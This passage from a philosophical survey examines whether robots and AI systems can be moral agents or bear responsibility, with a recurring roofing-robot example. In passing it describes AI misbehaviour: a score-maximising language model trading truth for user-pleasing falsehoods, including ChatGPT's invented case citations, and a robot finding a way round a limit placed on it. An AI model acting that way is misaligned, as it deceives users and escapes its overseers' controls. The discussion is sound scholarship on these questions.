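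She also worries about what people will do if they believe otherwise. An unstaffed railway station works well until a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The railway has saved a wage but no longer provides the help that any decent member of staff would have given. If the public accepted that machines were to blame for such failures, companies would have even more reason to replace people who can be held to account.

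Bryson thinks that because makers decide what a robot is, they have a duty to make robots that owners have no obligations to. A robot's body should be mass-produced and its memory continuously backed up elsewhere, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. It should not look human if that can be avoided, and its owner should have access to its program. In her later defence of the principles, she adds that manufacturers should not make their products like persons, since owning persons is wrong. If engineers could give a robot the capacity to suffer, doing so would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes.

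Bryson recognises two arguments here when she asks both which description of robots is accurate and which is appropriate. The argument about what people ought to build does not depend on the claim that robots can only ever be tools, and forbidding person-like robots would be pointless if nobody could ever build one.

The claim that people determine what robots do is weaker when a robot learns. A manufacturer that chooses a training method does not choose every habit the robot picks up, just as parents who choose a school do not determine what their child learns there. But the manufacturer can test the trained robot and refuse to sell it, so the decision to release the robot is a better basis for responsibility than the claim that the manufacturer determined its behaviour.

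### Johnson's moral entities

Deborah Johnson, who wrote one of the first textbooks on computer ethics, also holds only people responsible, but she gives machines a larger place in morality than comparing a robot to a power tool could suggest. In *Computer systems*, she argues that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She draws five conditions from the traditional account of moral agency and thinks that the behaviour of computers meets all of them except the one concerning the mind. Computers have no mental states, and even if we could describe them as having some, they would still lack what she calls "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

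When the robot puts a tile near the gutter, something inside it causes the movement, and the tile can hurt somebody. But according to Johnson, the robot never intends anything in the way the hired roofer intends to leave his net in the van.

Johnson sees a moral difference between the robot and a hailstone. Both behave from necessity once they are in motion, but people intentionally made the robot and put it to work. She therefore attributes intentionality to the system itself, meaning that its makers have directed it towards certain behaviour. When someone acts with a computer system, the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user contributes to the action, and *Computer systems* concludes that a moral evaluation should consider all three.

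In the roofing example, the manufacturer intended the robot to finish jobs quickly, the robot's program is directed at saving trips up and down the slope, and the firm intended to get this roof tiled above this street. Someone who examined only the firm's conduct would miss that the program counted trips but did not account for the pavement. Johnson's concept of a moral entity therefore serves much the same purpose as Brey's moral factor, and unlike Verbeek, she does not need a new concept of agency to explain why the design matters.

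Her appeal to freedom is harder to assess. If freedom means that nothing caused the agent's choice, the roofer probably lacks it too. If it means being able to act on reasons, she would still have to show that no computer could ever do so, which is close to what her opponents dispute.

Johnson's practical advice does not depend on settling this. In her opening remarks to a chapter of *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), she considers the claim that nobody can fully understand how AI algorithms work. She treats this claim, which someone might offer as an excuse, as a reason to adopt mechanisms that keep AI systems under human control, including holding people accountable for what the systems do.

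### Can a machine that optimises respond to norms?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026, preprint) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on freedom or consciousness. It concerns language models that developers train with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single score, and the developers then adjust the model so that its answers score highly.

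Sarma thinks that any being that responds to norms must be able to rule out some actions, whatever it would gain by them, and to stop when it is about to take one. A system built around one score can do neither, because training converts every value into points. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up when pleasing the user with a falsehood is worth 101. A larger penalty for falsehoods raises the number of points needed but doesn't rule them out.

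In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked it whether the cases were real and received a confident yes. In Sarma's view, they treated ChatGPT as a witness when it was more like a recording, which can be accurate but cannot keep or break a duty to tell the truth.

Sarma infers that the machine bears no responsibility and that responsibility falls on people. Designers are responsible for the architecture they chose. Deployers are responsible if they encourage others to treat the outputs as professional judgement or give them too little time to check the outputs. Operators are responsible for checking them. Sarma compares the machine to a microscope, which contributes to a diagnosis but does not share the doctor's responsibility for it.

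The proof applies only to systems in which maximising a score determines every internal step, and it is doubtful that language models work this way. The score shapes a model during training, but the trained model does not normally use it when answering a question. Sarma exempts human beings on very similar grounds. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but humans follow mechanisms of their own instead of calculating how many descendants they will have. A critic could say the same of a trained model. Sarma also leaves open whether engineers could build a different kind of machine that does respond to norms. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that one important kind of machine is an instrument.

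### Ethics sinks

The other recent restatement is about institutions. Imagine a woman asks a benefits office why her payments have stopped, and the clerk tells her that the system decided. The clerk did not make the decision, his manager never saw it, and everyone in the office speaks as though the software were responsible. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call this an "ethics sink". They define it as a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistakenly attribute moral agency to something else. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

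Schmitz and Bryson explain why software cannot take the clerk's place. Organisations hold people to account partly through rewards and penalties, which work because people cannot switch off their dislike of losing a job or going to prison. Engineers can make a program respond to penalties, but they can just as easily remove that response or delete the program's memory of being penalised.

Schmitz and Bryson compare AI to the muscles and ligaments of an organisation, or to its rules and procedures, which influence what officials do without being responsible for anything. They do not think it is simply a tool. A tool in the ordinary sense has a definite purpose and does something when a person applies it to a problem, and this description fits badly with a general-purpose system that takes part in much of an office's work. Bryson had earlier endorsed the statement that robots are "simply tools",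 so the comparison changes her description of machines but not her conclusion about responsibility.

They ask three things of a public body that uses AI. It should keep clear and just lines of human accountability, its staff should be able to verify that the system works correctly, and it should introduce AI only where this harms neither the body's ability to carry out legislation faithfully nor the long-term stability that a civil service provides. Verification does not always require understanding the software. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the result by reading the documents.

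Schmitz and Bryson also say that nobody can legitimately blame a person for outputs no human could have checked. This is an important limit on the view that people are always responsible. They would reply that buying a system nobody can check is itself a decision, and usually a negligent one.

### If not the robot, then who?

Boden and colleagues claim that when a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame", because a robot cannot be. This does not follow. The wind cannot be responsible for blowing a tile off a well-maintained roof, and perhaps nobody else is either. Sarma treats responsibility like a restaurant bill, which the other diners must cover if one of them cannot pay, but there is no fixed total of blame that somebody has to bear.

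Johnson's contrast between artefacts and natural objects helps to repair the argument. Unlike the wind, the robot was on the roof because people built it and put it there. So somebody always had duties before the accident, and the injured passer-by always has somebody to ask for an explanation afterwards. But if the manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the stacking, the manufacturer lacked the knowledge that blame requires.

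Even when someone is at fault, it may be hard to find out who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people and machines divide tasks and influence one another, which makes it harder to assign responsibility as systems become more complex. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that sometimes no person can reasonably be held responsible.

A legislature can make someone liable for the damage any robot does by declaring who must pay, but it cannot make anyone deserve blame that way. Müller believes that autonomous robots do not take moral responsibility away from people, and he refers to longer work with T. W. Simpson for the argument.

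The principles are therefore most convincing as rules about what people must do in advance. A register of robots and their keepers shows an injured person whom to approach first, but being listed in it does not show that a keeper did anything wrong.

### Prescott's objection to "just tools"

In *Robots are not just tools*, the roboticist Tony Prescott (2017) accepts that most current robots are little more than tools. He objects that the principles give no argument for concluding from this that robots must be tools. He argues that a tool can also be something else. For example, a companion robot may serve a function and also be something its owner has an emotional bond with. Prescott discloses that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots.

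Prescott separates what robots are from how people see them, which gives four possibilities. The principles cover the case in which robots are just tools and people see them that way unless a deceptive design misleads them. But people may also become attached to a robot that is plainly a machine. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers interpreted moving geometric shapes as living beings, mostly as people. In the other two possibilities, robots have significant psychological capacities, which people either notice or don't. Prescott doesn't claim such robots exist, but he thinks it rash to rule them out, partly because people might not recognise a robot that could suffer.

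Bryson replies to some of this in her defence of the principles. She says that they are meant only to advise people on how to bring robots within the law, not to settle what is possible. This would be more persuasive if the group had written that robots *should be* tools, rather than that they *are* tools. She is more convincing about attachment. People care about characters in novels without believing they exist, so a companion robot may not need to deceive people to comfort them. Prescott agrees that people can respond emotionally to the moving shapes without being fooled by them.

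His objection also weakens the word "just" more than it weakens the claim about responsibility. Like a dog, a robot could be a good companion without being responsible for a window it broke. To show that a robot was responsible, we would need to show that it could understand and follow moral demands, not only that someone was fond of it.

Still, a designer should learn something from Prescott. A woman walking under the scaffolding may assume that the robot has seen her and will wait, because a roofer would. She may assume this even if the robot looks nothing like a person and has a large label saying it is a machine. If the robot cannot see her, the manufacturer needs to do more than avoid deceiving her, for example by fitting a sensor or requiring a barrier.

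### Boddington on what a replaced worker used to do

Paula Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that if people are responsible and robots are not, as the principles state, then the workplace loses a responsible agent every time a robot replaces a worker. The worker's responsibilities then pass to other people, or everyone overlooks them.

Her main example is a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink, since many become dehydrated when they cannot easily reach or manage a cup. Suppose it works perfectly and never spills or scalds. The patients drink more, and some begin to wet the bed. Staff may then fit catheters, which can lead to lasting incontinence, and incontinent patients may stay in hospital longer because they need specialist accommodation. Other patients fall on the way to the toilet. The ward may be less safe than before even though the robot has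 done exactly what its designers intended.

A health care assistant who brings a patient a drink also does several other things. She may notice that he seems confused, or help him to the toilet before he tries to go alone. Boddington points out that managers may not know about such tasks, because junior staff do them and nobody writes them down. A manufacturer that works only from the job description will therefore build a robot that leaves part of the job undone. Responsibility may also change in character, because what used to count as carelessness by an assistant may now look like difficulty in operating a machine.

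Boddington doubts that one person can realistically be named as responsible for a robot in such a setting. Boden and colleagues can reply that they allow people to share liability, and that the name on the register is only a starting point. But sharing liability after an accident is different from deciding beforehand who will notice that a patient is confused. Boddington wants manufacturers to test robots where people will actually use them, and to work out with the users who does what. The view that only people are responsible survives this objection, but it requires those people to do a lot of work.

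### The verdict on the roofing robot

On this view the robot that stacked tiles by the gutter did nothing wrong, because it had no duties. The manufacturer has to explain why it let the robot change where it put tiles, what limits it set, and how it tested them. The firm has to explain why it ran the robot above an open pavement and how often anyone looked at the roof. Neither can simply tell the passer-by that the robot decided.

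They also have to consider what the human roofer did besides laying tiles. He could hear children coming out of school and wait for them to pass, notice a loose tile on the neighbouring house, or shout a warning when something slipped. The robot does none of this unless someone designs it to, so the firm must give these tasks to a person or have the manufacturer equip the robot to do them adequately.

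If the manufacturer and the firm did all of this and the tile fell anyway, Boden and colleagues would still say that a human is to blame, but their argument does not support that conclusion. The law may make the firm pay, and the passer-by may well be entitled to the money, but she could be wrong to think that anyone had been careless towards her.

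## The view that some machines are moral agents without being persons

Suppose the manufacturer and the roofing firm took every reasonable precaution and the tile fell anyway. On the view that every machine is a tool, nobody did anything wrong, and the robot could not have done wrong. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders think this leaves something out, because the robot caused harm and might cause the same harm again. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue for a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. Sullins builds on their account but goes further, since he thinks a sufficiently capable robot would also have responsibilities, without needing to be a person.

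Floridi and Sanders agree with critics that a robot cannot deserve blame, but they do not think a moral agent must be responsible for its actions. They therefore reject part of what Brey calls the standard conception of moral agency, in which responsibility is a defining feature.

### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think people disagree about what an agent is partly because they focus on different features of the same thing. They imagine overhearing a conversation about an object that nobody names. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and its single owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine isn't the original one. Carole, an economist, says the spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, and each of them describes it correctly but ignores what interests the others.

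An observable is a variable together with a statement of what it represents, such as the number of previous owners. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Anne's level includes the number of owners but nothing about the engine. Floridi and Sanders do not conclude that any level is as good as any other. Someone thinking of buying the car would want to know what both Anne and Ben know.

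At a given level, an object's state at any moment consists of the values of its observables, and the object follows rules for moving from one state to another. It is an agent at that level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other. Autonomous here means only that it can change its state without directly responding to something outside it. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules it follows.

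A doorbell is interactive because it rings when pressed, but it never rings by itself. A wall clock moves its hands without prompting, but always by the same rule. The roofing robot picks up tiles, avoids chimneys, and starts its next trip without waiting for a signal. After two days of work, it has also changed its rule for placing tiles, so it meets all three criteria, at least for someone who watches it that long.

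Whether a machine seems adaptable depends on what the observer can see. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. It has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If MENACE loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made in that game. If it draws or wins, the operator adds beads of the same colours, which makes it more likely to repeat those moves. After enough games it never loses.

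Someone who watches a single game sees MENACE respond to its opponent but cannot see it learn. Over a long tournament, the observer sees it improve, and at this level of observation it is an agent. An observer who can also look inside the boxes sees that one fixed procedure has governed the beads throughout. The rules do not change at that level, so MENACE is neither adaptable nor an agent.

The same goes for the roofing robot. The foreman who has watched it all week sees an agent, while an engineer who can read its code and memory sees a program that updates some numbers in a fixed way. Floridi and Sanders accept this result. They point out that most people who use software today can't see its code, so a level that omits the code is appropriate for them. This is awkward, because if the manufacturer published the code and the contents of the robot's memory, customers could view the robot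 at a level where it was no longer an agent, even though it would be just as likely to drop a tile on someone.

### A moral threshold with numbers

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they call any agent capable of such actions a moral agent. They imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a security camera in a hospital. Both record a patient's condition, change the treatment in light of new information and learn from earlier cases. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but the camera does not show which. Floridi and Sanders think that if we would call both moral agents before finding out, we have no good reason to stop calling either one a moral agent afterwards.

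On this view, people judge an agent's conduct with a threshold function, which takes the values of the observables and returns another value. They set a limit on that value in advance, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good at that level of abstraction if it always stays within the tolerance, and morally evil if one of its own actions takes the value above it. For an email filter, the value might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly.

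Suppose the roofing robot's observables are the number of loose tiles within a metre of the gutter and the number of people on the pavement below. The threshold function multiplies the two, and the firm sets the tolerance at 10.

| Time | Loose tiles near the gutter | People below | Value | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Wednesday, 8:00 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
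| Wednesday, 8:40 | 12 | 1 | 12 | No |

By this measure the robot becomes morally evil at 8:40 on Wednesday, when someone walks under the stack, even if no tile falls. If the firm had put a barrier on the pavement, the robot could have behaved in the same dangerous way and remained good. It would also have remained good with a tolerance of 15. The function is crude, since it treats one tile above twelve people as no worse than twelve tiles above one person.

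The method is still useful, because stating a limit in advance lets everyone check whether the robot has kept to it and lets people who disagree about the limit see what they disagree about. But Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that human beings use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. So the robot's "morality" is a record of whether it stayed within a safety limit, and the firm still has to defend its choice of 10.

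### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders say that an agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source. To be responsible as well, the agent must have had the relevant intentions or other states of mind. "Accountable" normally implies having to explain oneself, but in their sense the robot can be accountable for the injury without being able to explain anything.

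Floridi and Sanders compare machines that are moral agents but not persons to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a lost walker is the source of something good, and the walker may be very grateful, but the search was a game to the dog. They also give the example of Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both. They regard him as accountable but not responsible. The dog is a better model for the robot, because Oedipus could understand what he had done, and he blinded himself when he found out.

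This kind of accountability is close to causal responsibility in Hart's classification, but it applies only to agents. An earthquake can cause an injury, but it doesn't learn. The difference matters in practice because a machine that learned a dangerous behavior on one roof may repeat it on the next.

Floridi and Sanders therefore propose ways to censure a machine, modelled on how societies deal with people who break their rules. People can monitor and modify the machine, disconnect it from the rest of the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. They note that antivirus programs already offer similar choices for an infected file. In the roofing case, the manufacturer could first limit how many tiles the robot may stack. If the robot found a way round the limit, the firm could take it off roofs and stop it from passing on what it has learned to other robots. If nothing else worked,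 the manufacturer could erase the learned program.

They also ask which parts of a professional code could apply to machines. The 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, had sixteen ethical guidelines, and they think nearly all make sense for an artificial agent. They are less sure about the duty to improve public understanding of computing, but add that it may not be reasonable to expect this of a human software engineer either.

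"Censure" is a misleading word for repairing a robot. Floridi later wrote that re-engineering a harmful program no more punishes it than raising a river's banks punishes the river for flooding. Car manufacturers also recall models with faulty brakes without morally condemning the cars. But the proposal has a practical advantage, because the firm can stop the robot on the day of the accident and have it corrected before anyone has worked out who, if anyone, was to blame. Floridi and Sanders also hope that people will be less inclined to insist on blaming someone if they can name the robot as the source of the harm. Avoiding false blame is a good aim, but investigators could also achieve it by saying that they had not found a culprit.

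### Sullins's three tests

Sullins wants to show more than that a robot can be a source of harm. He uses the guide dog as a counterexample to the scheme of user, tool and victim. It is supposed to show that we already share moral credit with something people trained for a purpose. The dog bonds with its owner and has to cope with streets its trainer never saw. Unlike a white cane, which goes wherever its owner points it, a guide dog learns in training to disobey an order to walk into traffic.

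Sullins gives two reasons for praising the dog itself. The less controversial one is that a thing that performs its function well has as much moral value as the actions it makes possible. But a good cane also helps its owner across the road, so this does not distinguish the dog from a tool. The other is that the dog has wants and a well-being of its own, which may give it rights and perhaps a few small responsibilities. This reason excludes the cane, but it also excludes any robot without wants or well-being.

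The example is therefore a better argument for describing more than two roles than for the claim that robots deserve praise. Sullins argues that a robot is a moral agent if it passes all of three tests, which he thinks we should apply at a reasonable level of abstraction.

The first test is whether the robot is significantly autonomous in the engineer's sense, which a remotely operated robot is not. Sullins warns that distance from the victim may make it easier for the operator to decide to do harm, but that concern is about the operator.

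The second is whether the robot's behaviour is intentional. Sullins counts it as intentional if it is so complex that we are forced to explain it by attributing to the robot a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. He does not require proof of real intentions, since he thinks nobody could provide that for human beings either.

The third test is whether the robot is in a position of responsibility. The robot passes if we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a duty to somebody. Sullins's example is a robot nurse that does everything a human nurse does and seems to believe that it must look after the patient. The belief may be merely apparent, as long as it guides what the robot does when it faces a moral problem.

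The roofing robot passes the first test, because nobody directs its work from moment to moment. It probably fails the second. We might say that it wanted to save some trips, but we needn't suppose that it meant to help or hurt anybody. Sullins writes elsewhere in the paper, though, that harmful behaviour need only seem deliberate and calculated, and building a careful stack of tiles might meet that looser standard. The robot clearly fails the third test, because the pavement made no difference to where it put the tiles. It would still fail if a sensor stopped it whenever someone walked below, since a simple reflex would explain the stopping.

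An AI agent is a harder case. It is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other programs and accounts. Suppose the roofing firm uses one, built on a language model, to book jobs, order materials and write to customers. The agent reads a forecast of high winds, hires a barrier for the pavement, and asks the foreman to clear the roof. In its message, it writes that the firm owes the neighbours a safe street.

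It passes the test of autonomy if it can do all this without anyone's approval, but not if the office manager decides every step. The simplest explanation of its behaviour is that it was trying to protect the neighbours, so it also seems to pass the test of intention. Its job involves some responsibility, and it writes as though it understood this. Based on this one message, Sullins would apparently have to accept it as a moral agent.

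But a language model learns from a great deal of text by people who care about their neighbours, so it can write a caring message without any stable concern for the neighbours. To find out whether the apparent duty guides its behaviour, the firm would have to check whether it still hires the barrier when the budget is tight or nobody has mentioned safety. An agent that dropped the barrier as soon as somebody asked it to cut costs would fail the third test, however well it wrote. If the agent passed this work on to other programs, Sullins would apply the tests to the whole group.

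Sullins says that the robot nurse he describes would be quite a machine and that nobody yet offers one. He still concludes that even modest robots are moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. This conclusion is harder to accept than his statement about the nurse. He also believes that such machines would have rights, which is a separate question.

### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

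The philosopher Kenneth Himma thinks that no machine could be a moral agent unless it was conscious. Moral agents are conventionally required to choose freely and to know right from wrong, and he argues that both requirements presuppose consciousness. He also thinks it makes no sense to praise or punish something that could never feel pride or shame. Consciousness alone is not enough, so a cat can be conscious without being a moral agent.

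Carissa Véliz makes a related argument using "moral zombies", her term for imaginary beings that behave exactly like moral agents but have no experiences. A moral zombie would apologise for stepping on your foot without knowing what pain is like. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble such beings. An algorithm can have a list of values with a number beside each, but if it feels nothing, nothing on the list matters to it. She concludes that algorithms cannot understand moral reasons or act on them, and so can be neither autonomous nor accountable.

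Floridi and Sanders can accept nearly all of this as an account of responsibility. They reply that nobody can look inside another mind, so we should judge agents by what we can observe, and consider states of mind only when we want to know who is responsible. Himma's point about praise and shame doesn't affect their view, because they don't propose to praise or shame anything. It is a more serious problem for Sullins, who holds that robots would have responsibilities on the basis of beliefs they merely appear to have.

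One could also doubt that understanding a wrong requires having felt it. People born unable to feel pain can still understand why they must not burn anyone. Véliz could reply that these people have been frightened, lonely or sad, and that they understand pain through those feelings. A machine that felt nothing would have no such feelings to draw on.

Sullins is right that we cannot prove that another person has a mind. But we have good evidence that other people do, because they have bodies and brains like ours and have told us about their feelings in words they did not learn entirely from text. When a language model writes that it is sorry, its training is enough to explain the sentence. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model feels sorry, though this does not rule out that a machine could.

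### Goals and rules that came from someone else

Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI to hold on to a globe, which stood for doing right, or to drop it, which stood for doing wrong. Bringsjord argues that PERI never chooses freely, because its program determines what it does and adding a random element would only replace the program with chance. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry similarly shape human beings, so the same argument would also rule out humans as moral agents.

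Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), try to answer that reply. They are dissatisfied with arguments based on a capacity robots lack, because a roboticist can always promise to build it into the next model. So they grant for the sake of argument that engineers will one day give robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because of how they acquired these capacities.

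Their argument relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has Beth secretly brainwashed. She now has exactly Ann's values, enjoys the long days and approves of them when she thinks about it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not because of how they came to have their values, even though the two no longer differ in any relevant psychological respect.

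According to Mele, a person has been compelled to have a value if she cannot get rid of it and did not arrange this herself. He extends the idea to a being that a devil creates with fixed values, even though it had no earlier values to override. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this being. The roofing robot can learn new ways to stack tiles, but it would have had no motivation to learn anything if an engineer had not first given it a goal, such as finishing quickly. Everything it learned afterwards served that goal, which it could not give up.

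They contrast this with the son of a tyrannical soldier, who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years he begins to feel uneasy about the killing, questions everything he was brought up to believe and becomes a peace activist. He was still able to change, even though his father had shaped him.

This is a better answer than Bringsjord's, since it explains why one kind of outside influence might matter more than another. But Hakli and Mäkelä also say that compulsion doesn't have to come from another agent, so evolution could compel us too. Nobody chooses to mind being in pain, and very few people could stop minding. If such attitudes undermine responsibility, the mercenary may not be responsible either. If he is responsible because he can still reflect on how to live with them, then a robot with a fixed goal and the same ability might be responsible as well. Some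 trained machines also may not keep the goal their developers used in training, for the reason that also limited Sarma's argument. Hakli and Mäkelä claim only to support, not prove, the common intuition that robots are not responsible.

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Patrick Hew asks where a machine's rules came from. He begins with a mousetrap, which follows the rule "if the pressure on the trigger is high enough, snap shut". People supplied that whole rule, so the mousetrap deserves no praise or blame.

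For a more complicated machine, we ask where its rules came from, then where the rules of that source came from, and so on. If every chain ends with a human outside the system, the machine is not a moral agent, and Hew holds those humans responsible. The rule for stacking tiles by the gutter, for example, came from the robot's learning program, which came from engineers. Hew thinks the same test rules out all the technology he could foresee in the mid-2010s, including programs that modify themselves, because some of the code that does the modifying stays as a programmer wrote it.

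Hew's test is useful against the excuse that a designer's responsibility dwindles with each step between her and the result. A designer might make this excuse if her machine built another machine, which built another, until after a thousand generations the last one built a mousetrap. Hew replies that the result is an ordinary mousetrap, and people are responsible for mousetraps. Similarly, a manufacturer cannot reduce its responsibility for the roofing robot by putting more programs between its engineers and the roof.

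It is less clear that the test treats people and machines alike. Hew proposes that an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules, so the chain of suppliers never has to end with someone else. But he does not show how she supplies them, given that her first rules came from her parents and her genes gave her the ability to learn. Hew allows that a machine might pass his test if it could rewrite even the part that does the rewriting, until nothing of the original remained. It would still have to meet any other conditions for moral agency.

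Hew concludes that the machine bears no responsibility and that people retain all of it. The first claim follows if his test is sound. The second faces the same objection as the claim that a human must always be to blame, because supplying a rule is not enough to make someone blameworthy if nobody could have foreseen what the rule would do.

### Johnson and Miller on the hidden makers

Deborah Johnson, who calls computer systems moral entities but not moral agents, wrote a reply to Floridi and Sanders with the computer scientist Keith Miller. Johnson and Miller accept that levels of abstraction are useful for some purposes. But they argue that a level at which the machine appears to act alone can hide the people who designed it and put it to work, which is dangerous when deciding who is responsible. They want us to describe computer systems in ways that keep them connected to those people.

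The table of tiles and pedestrians illustrates their point. It has columns for the tiles and the people on the pavement, but none for the engineer who left the pavement out of the program or the manager who decided against a barrier. Anyone who had only the table would conclude that the robot went wrong on Wednesday morning, and could not tell that somebody had made a bad decision in the spring.

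Hew adds, following Johnson and Miller, that Floridi and Sanders would need to establish a level of abstraction at which we can say what it is to be moral. The ability to cause good or evil seems too little for this. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a 2012 critique, likewise objects that no level is the natural one and that the level Floridi and Sanders choose for morality is too simple.

Floridi and Sanders have a partial reply. They count organisations as agents too, so at another level the manufacturer is also a source of the harm, and investigators can use both levels. They also say that some levels serve a given purpose better than others. But if the purpose is to prevent the next accident, a level that includes the makers is usually better, because the makers can change every robot they sell. Floridi and Sanders also recommend dealing directly with a harmful program instead of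 looking for its creator, which makes Johnson and Miller's worry more reasonable.

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe think this debate has become unproductive. One side says that moral agency requires consciousness or free will, the other says that the right behaviour is enough, and neither can persuade the other or tell a roofing firm what to do. Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far to include machines in the practices in which we normally treat one another as moral agents, instead of asking what moral agency is and whether machines have it.

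A building site has several such practices, and the robot might belong in some but not others. An accident report should name it as a source of the injury. It could be sensible to let the robot refuse an order to move tiles while someone is standing below, as we would want a roofer to do, though whether engineers can program it to recognise such cases is a separate question. Demanding an apology from it would be pointless. Letting it sign the certificate that the site is safe would be worse than pointless, because the signature matters only if the signatory can be made to answer for it.

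This is the most helpful of the replies, since the firm can make all of these decisions without settling what consciousness is. It still depends partly on the older questions. An apology from the robot is pointless because of what the robot is, and if Himma and Véliz are wrong about that, the practice might have to change. But the firm needs to know only what matters to each practice, which is often much less than a complete theory of moral agency.

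### Are designers more like parents or trainers?

Sullins says that programmers are partly responsible for an autonomous robot's actions, much as parents contribute to their children's moral decisions without being the only cause of them. The comparison may understate programmers' responsibility. Parents become less responsible for a child because the child gradually becomes able to take responsibility herself. If she breaks a neighbour's window at twenty-five, she can apologise, pay for it and decide to be more careful. A robot that has laid roof tiles for two years may be much better at the work, but it is no more able to take over responsibility from its manufacturer than when it was new.

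Sullins would instead treat the machines that people are likely to have in the near future like trained guard dogs. In his view, the most important moral decision is whether to own and operate one at all, and most of the praise or blame for what it does belongs to its owners and operators.

A good trainer tests a dog in real traffic before placing it with anyone, teaches the new owner what the dog can and cannot do, and visits later, taking the dog back if it has started chasing cats. The manufacturer of a robot that learns has similar duties. It should test the robot above a street where a failure won't hurt anyone, and tell the firm that buys it which habits the robot might acquire. Because the robot, unlike a hammer, can pick up habits after the sale, the manufacturer should also keep checking what it has learned. If the manufacturer uses a numerical threshold, it should record who chose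 the number and why.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf ask in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. According to Hew, they answer that the designer keeps some of the responsibility, whereas Hew would say that people keep all of it.

Calling the robot a moral agent does not by itself reduce anyone's share of the blame. If two roofers carelessly tip a stack of tiles off a roof together, each may be as much to blame as if he had done it alone. The manufacturer's blame can be reduced if it couldn't have foreseen or prevented the stacking, but that doesn't depend on what we call the robot. On Floridi and Sanders's account, the robot has no responsibility to share, since it is accountable only as the source of the harm.

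A firm can, however, pass on a duty. If it hires a competent roofer and gives him a net and enough time to put it up, it has done much of what it owes the people below, and he is to blame if he leaves the net in the van. The firm can pass this duty to him because he understands what the net is for, others can reasonably expect him to use it, and he can answer for it if he doesn't. A robot that met these conditions would relieve the firm of some of its work and some of its blame. The robot that stacked tiles by the gutter does not meet them, so the firm is still responsible for protecting the people below.

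## Should engineers build moral judgement into machines?

The firm that sends a robot onto a roof is still responsible for the people below, but it may want the robot to help protect them. Suppose a storm is coming, the roof is half open above a family at home, and children leaving school are about to walk past. The robot exposes somebody to a risk whether it keeps laying tiles or stops, so it may need to weigh the two risks, even if it could never deserve blame for weighing them badly. We therefore don't need to settle whether machines are responsible for anything before asking whether engineers should build moral judgement into them.

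### Why some machines might need it

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, begin from the variety of situations a machine may meet. A lift's designer can foresee nearly everything that will happen to it, but this is impossible for the designer of a machine that does many jobs, far from her and in places she has never seen. In a passage that Winfield, Blum and Liu quote in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Wallach and Allen write that people can trust such a machine only if they are confident that it will keep to appropriate norms, and that this "goes beyond traditional product safety". They think the machine must take account of the harm its actions might do when choosing between them, though they allow that words such as "knowledge" may apply to it only as metaphors.

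Wallach and Allen distinguish operational from functional morality. A child safety lock has operational morality because it reflects its designers' concern for children but makes no assessments of its own. A machine has functional morality if it can assess and respond to moral challenges itself.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson share the worry about harm from increasingly autonomous machines, but they also hope to improve ethics. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) point out that a programmer has to make a moral theory precise before a computer can follow it. They also expect that machines with an ethical dimension could do jobs that we now think only people should do.

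### Rules from above, learning from below

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe three ways to build moral judgement into a machine. Engineers can program a moral theory directly, which is the top-down approach. They can also work from the bottom up, training a program on many examples of right and wrong choices, much as they would train one to recognise cats. The third way is to combine the two.

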